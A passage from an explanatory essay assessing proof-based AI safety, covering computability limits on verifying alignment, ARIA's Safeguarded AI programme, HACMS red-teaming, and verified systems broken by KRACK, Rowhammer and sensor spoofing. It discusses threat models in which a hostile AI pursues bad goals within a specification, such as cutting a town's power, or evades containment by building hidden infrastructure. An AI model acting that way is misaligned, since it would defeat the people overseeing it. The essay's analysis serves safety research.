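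The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs eventually stop. A always gives a verdict, which may be "don't know", and always gives the same verdict on the same program. Another program, G, runs A on G's own code. If A's verdict is that G stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops immediately. A safe A can't give the verdict that G stops, because that would make the verdict false. So A gives a different verdict, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and prove that G stops, but A can never give that verdict.

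The theorem is correct, but it barely weakens the case for proof. A gatekeeper that can't approve G will reject it, which is no loss because nobody needs G. The theorem's definition of safety also concerns false claims rather than harm. Panigrahy and Sharan themselves say practical systems could rely on looser definitions.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a broader claim about AGI, which it defines as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. It defines an alignment property as a requirement on what a program computes that some programs meet and others don't. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets such a requirement.

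Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search could in principle check a single fixed, finite machine, but the search may take impossibly long, and no single algorithm can do the same for all finite machines. Nor can any algorithm always tell in advance whether a safe system will remain safe after it next rewrites itself. He concludes that no verifier for general AI can be infallible, practical to run and able to recognise every safe system as safe, all at once.

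In reply to such arguments, Omohundro says that engineers can design programs that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. For example, nobody can predict how long a program will take to solve a hard puzzle, but it is easy to prove that the program finishes on time if it stops searching after a minute and switches to a safe fallback.

This is a convincing reply to both papers. The gatekeeper gives up completeness by rejecting anything without a proof, including some things that are safe. It can apply the same rule to an AI's next version of itself. Gumbau Mezquita is right that proof-carrying code blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That could put a verified AI at a serious disadvantage against an unverified competitor, but it doesn't make verification impossible.

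People have read too much into such theorems before. An earlier paper used computability theory to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, and many popular summaries took it to mean that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, notes that this broader claim, if true, would have huge implications for the long-established field of formal verification.

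### Safe from AI, or safe AI?

A commenter on Dickson's essay distinguishes between proving that software is safe from attack and proving that it is harmless to everything else. Engineers mainly need to reason about the program itself to show that it keeps doing what its owner wants, whatever an attacker sends it. The commenter thinks improved versions of today's methods could do this.

Suppose the program sends a database server on the internet a series of requests that each look ordinary but together trigger a bug nobody knows about. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs. The commenter knows of no verification technique that comes close to providing this, and expects the same problem to be much worse in biology.

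When another reader asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro answered that he focuses on infrastructure that AI cannot break. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that doesn't leak signals and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. The first three goals mostly require proofs that systems are safe from attack, which makes his programme far more plausible than one that has to prove an AI harmless. The social mechanisms face the same difficulty as chatbots, because someone would have to define manipulation formally.

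Secure infrastructure doesn't change an AI's goals, and Ammann says explicitly that her approach tries to contain a powerful AI without changing them. An AI with bad goals could also pursue them within the rules. For example, if a gatekeeper guarantees only that no power line overloads, an AI could cut off a town's power without violating the specification.

The same reader objected that a hostile AI could avoid protected infrastructure and build its own in hiding, perhaps underground. Omohundro called this "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before that infrastructure exists to be the most dangerous. Secure systems would still help in that period. One commenter on Ammann's post notes that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so even a company that built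 a trustworthy AI could lose a copy to someone who would misuse it.

### Attacking the world model

Even a proof about infrastructure depends on a description of the world, and an adversary can look for mistakes in that description. The tank's specification limits the temperature readings, not the temperature itself. Suppose an attacker cools the sensor by an extra half degree each minute. Real disturbances never exceed 0.3 degrees, so even with the added cooling, the readings change by no more than the model allows, and the monitor detects nothing. The tank overheats, but every reading stays below 100 °C and the proof remains valid.

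An engineer who discovers the attack can add the sensor to the model and prove the result again, but that patches the model instead of the code. The (1−ε)^n bound doesn't help much either if engineers estimated ε from normal operation, because an attacker looks for the conditions in which the model fails.

Omohundro recognises the problem, writing that "every aspect which is unproven is a potential vulnerability". Cryptographers already rely on unproven assumptions. They prove many systems secure by assuming that certain calculations are hard, and quantum computers would make some of those calculations easy. Omohundro would also treat well-tested assumptions of physics as axioms. He admits that this is risky because a powerful AI might find a way to violate them, though he thinks that unlikely. He would like a justified estimate of the probability, but doesn't think the philosophical groundwork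 for one exists.

Advocates can limit the problem by stating which adversaries a proof covers. Omohundro wants proofs against a specified class of attacker, and Ammann excludes AIs that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. These limits are sensible, but they weaken Tegmark's argument that no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is provably impossible, because a more intelligent attacker may find something that the proof's assumptions wrongly rule out.

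A proof still leaves such an attacker with fewer targets. If the tank's control software provably follows its rules, the attacker has to attack the sensor, the heater, the chip or some other part of the trusted base. Defenders can ask a red team to test the proof's assumptions about these parts first, though finding no flaws wouldn't show that the assumptions are true.

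## What have verified software and ARIA's programme shown so far?

The best-known test of verified software against skilled attackers was the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of drones and ground vehicles, and a red team then attacked the rebuilt systems. ARIA uses HACMS as its leading example of proof working in practice. Kathleen Fisher, the founding manager of HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

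### What the red team could and couldn't break

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and found serious flaws in every one. The team could connect to a quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then take control of the quadcopter.

The researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. They proved that the software is memory safe, which rules out the buffer overflows behind many attacks. They also proved that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that any valid message reaching the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

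The red team then had another six weeks, with all the source code and design documents, to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, and failed. The researchers later applied their tools to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. The red team had six weeks with that too and could not break its defences, according to a magazine article that the blogger Patrick Durusau reposted.

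The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that need physical access. The proofs did not cover radio jamming, which can stop messages from arriving. When the red team first attacked the rebuilt quadcopter, it had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow satellite-guided routes.

Participants disagreed about how complete the success was. In August 2017, Darren Cofer of the contractor Rockwell Collins said his team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). A month later, Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, credited the systems with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack but reported that vulnerabilities remained at the end (*The Fracture Project*, 2017). If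 the proofs were valid, they must not have covered those vulnerabilities.

One flaw that the red team found by hand allowed a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. A proof that a vehicle drops unauthenticated messages doesn't prevent this, because the recorded message has valid credentials. The specification would also have to require, for example, that the vehicle accept each message only once. Draper Laboratory later found the same attack with an automatic checking tool, so formal methods can catch such a flaw if someone thinks to check for it.

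HACMS is better evidence for careful engineering in general than for proof. The original quadcopter had no security. The researchers changed its processor, gave it an operating system and rewrote its communications code. The programme had no comparison team doing the same work without proofs.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, offer a fairer comparison. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah ran randomly generated programs through CompCert and a range of ordinary compilers. Each of the ordinary compilers sometimes produced wrong code. CompCert did too at first, but the errors came from parts that its proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed those, the team found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time. Since all the compilers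 went through the same test, this is good evidence that the proof made a difference.

### Where verified systems fail

A system can still be open to attack if the proof covers the wrong property. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attack called KRACK could still get around the encryption.

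The attacker blocks the phone's final message, so the access point sends the previous one again. The phone then installs the same key again and resets the counter meant to make the encryption of each packet unique. As a result, it encrypts two packets, p₁ and p₂, with the same stream of bits k. The attacker sees p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Combining these with ⊕ cancels k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂, so an attacker who can guess the first packet can read the second.

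The key stays secret throughout, so the theorem was true. The fault was in the specification, which didn't require the phone to install each key only once. Manufacturers patched the flaw.

Other failures come from the trusted base. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code met the unverified code that handles things like files and network messages. A few were in the specifications or the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

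Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can flip bits in the next row. A year later, Google researchers used this effect, called Rowhammer, to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer. Proofs about operating systems normally assume that memory keeps whatever the software stores there. On a vulnerable chip, an attacker could therefore defeat a verified operating system without finding any mistake in its code or its proof.

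In each of these cases, the proven properties held as long as the assumptions behind them did. This supports the advocates' claim that proof can eliminate whole classes of flaw. Proof reduced the need for patching, but people still had to find and patch the remaining flaws.

### What proof costs

DARPA reports that the HACMS tools have since reached parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries. But Ammann concedes in SoTA Letters that formal methods remain "a specialist's instrument". One reason is cost.

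The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. HACMS researchers used it on several vehicles, including a self-driving heavy transporter, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. By ARIA's figures, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or one for every 340 lines or so. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years. ARIA notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, so the true figure would probably be higher. CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

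Proving fewer properties takes less work. Verifying the quadcopter's 80,000 lines at seL4's rate would have taken about 230 person-years, but the researchers had a version ready for the red team after 16 months. Their proofs covered a handful of security properties, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires. They also wrote much of the quadcopter's code in a language that prevents memory errors automatically.

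### Has AI changed the cost?

In 2024, Dickson expected that AI would not greatly help with formal verification until it was superintelligent. The following year, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested ordinary language models on what they call vericoding, which means writing a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. According to ARIA, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean.

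Part of the difference comes from how much of the proof the model has to write. Dafny passes many steps to an automatic solver, while Lean generally needs them written out in more detail. These solvers were improving long before language models arrived. Fisher and colleagues cite a test of solvers for logical formulas, all run on the same computer. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

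Most of the benchmark's tasks are short programs, so the results are weak evidence of how much work it would take to verify an operating system. A more realistic example came in 2026, when the team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. As Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters, the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

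Dickson's forecast already looks wrong for proofs about software. AI can do much of the work that made seL4 expensive without being superintelligent. Neither result bears on Dickson's doubts about modelling the physical world.

However, making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the specification right. If C compresses a file and D decompresses it, the property that Ammann describes is D(C(x)) = x for every file x. A program that leaves every file unchanged, with C(x) = x and D(x) = x, also has this property. The property also doesn't restrict what D does with files that C didn't produce, and an attacker would send one of those, such as a tiny file that expands until it fills the computer's memory. To rule that out, someone has to add a limit on memory use to the specification.

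AI can suggest such additions, but no proof can show that a specification includes everything people care about. ARIA expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so it is funding tools that help people review them, for example by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions.

Sometimes there is no precise description to base a specification on. Processor makers typically describe how their chips should behave in hundreds of pages of prose, and ARIA notes that ambiguities emerge when two chips built from the same description behave differently. ARIA also expects relentless AI proof search to expose any bugs in proof checkers, so it suggests verifying the checkers as one goal for teams.

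### How ARIA's plan changed

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 with David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, as its director. It has £59m in funding and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; training AI systems to use those tools; and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

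Funding for all three parts went ahead at first. In early 2025, ARIA offered £14.2m to teams building the software tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. In April it backed nine teams to work on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A team at the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

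In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had planned to give £18m to a non-profit. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general-purpose AI would soon have many of the skills he had wanted to pay for. ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants anyway. It moved the money to the tools, which it wanted to extend to a much wider range of systems.

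ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems. The round was meant to help show that companies could offer AI through something much safer than a general-purpose chatbot. But ARIA wrote that rapid advances in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

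The reasoning is sound, because a gatekeeper does little good if attackers can use an equally dangerous model without one. Omohundro has the same worry about models small enough to run on a phone. But "falsified" is a strong word, since Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026.

In 2026, Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Her thesis for the programme, published in May, drops the goal of building a consensus around gatekeepers, because ARIA no longer thinks such a consensus is likely to form in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Power grids, supply chains and medical devices remain possible later applications.

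### The new cybersecurity trial

ARIA's cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can make the HACMS approach affordable. Its May 2026 call offered £20m, including £2.5m to £3.5m for each team building verified software. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and they spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the work throughout. All specifications and proofs must be public.

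ARIA has since chosen eight projects and raised the total to £22m. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call, ARIA scheduled the first projects to start on 1 September 2026, which would put the first red-team week in mid-October. ARIA has not announced any red-team results.

One week without a successful attack will be weaker evidence than HACMS's six weeks, especially because the red team must split its attention between several projects. But the team will have AI to help it and will get another chance with each new cycle. If it does break something, the most useful result will be the location of the fault, because a flaw in a specification would point to a different problem from a flaw in a chip.

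One of ARIA's example targets, a program that decides which devices may connect to a private network, shows how much a proof can leave out. The proof would show that only authorised devices can get in, but it would assume that the system that issues identities works correctly. An attacker who tricks an employee into approving a false identity could get in without violating the theorem.

Such an attack falls outside what ARIA calls pure cyber, and so do many real breaches. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes four security failures in a single week in which the code did what its developers had written it to do. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in the problem. The failures included a break-in at the web-hosting company Vercel through an outside AI tool with too much access, and a backdoor that the password manager Bitwarden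 shipped because a supplier had been compromised. At Lovable, an AI app builder, any user could read any other user's project. A proof of the right specification could have prevented the Lovable failure, but proofs about Vercel's or Bitwarden's own code probably wouldn't have stopped the other two.

ARIA estimates pure cyber's share of the cost of attacks, and calculates from this that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. That is probably too optimistic. Attackers who could no longer exploit software would put more effort into tricking employees and compromising suppliers, which would offset some of the savings.

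ARIA has narrowed its ambition for AI safety. In 2024 it wanted to show how to put powerful AI itself behind mathematical guarantees, and it now mainly wants to protect software from attackers who use AI. ARIA changed course because of rapid AI progress and fading hopes of international agreement, not because verified systems had beaten attackers in a new trial, so the change isn't new evidence that proof works better than patching. That evidence still comes mainly from older projects such as HACMS and CompCert.
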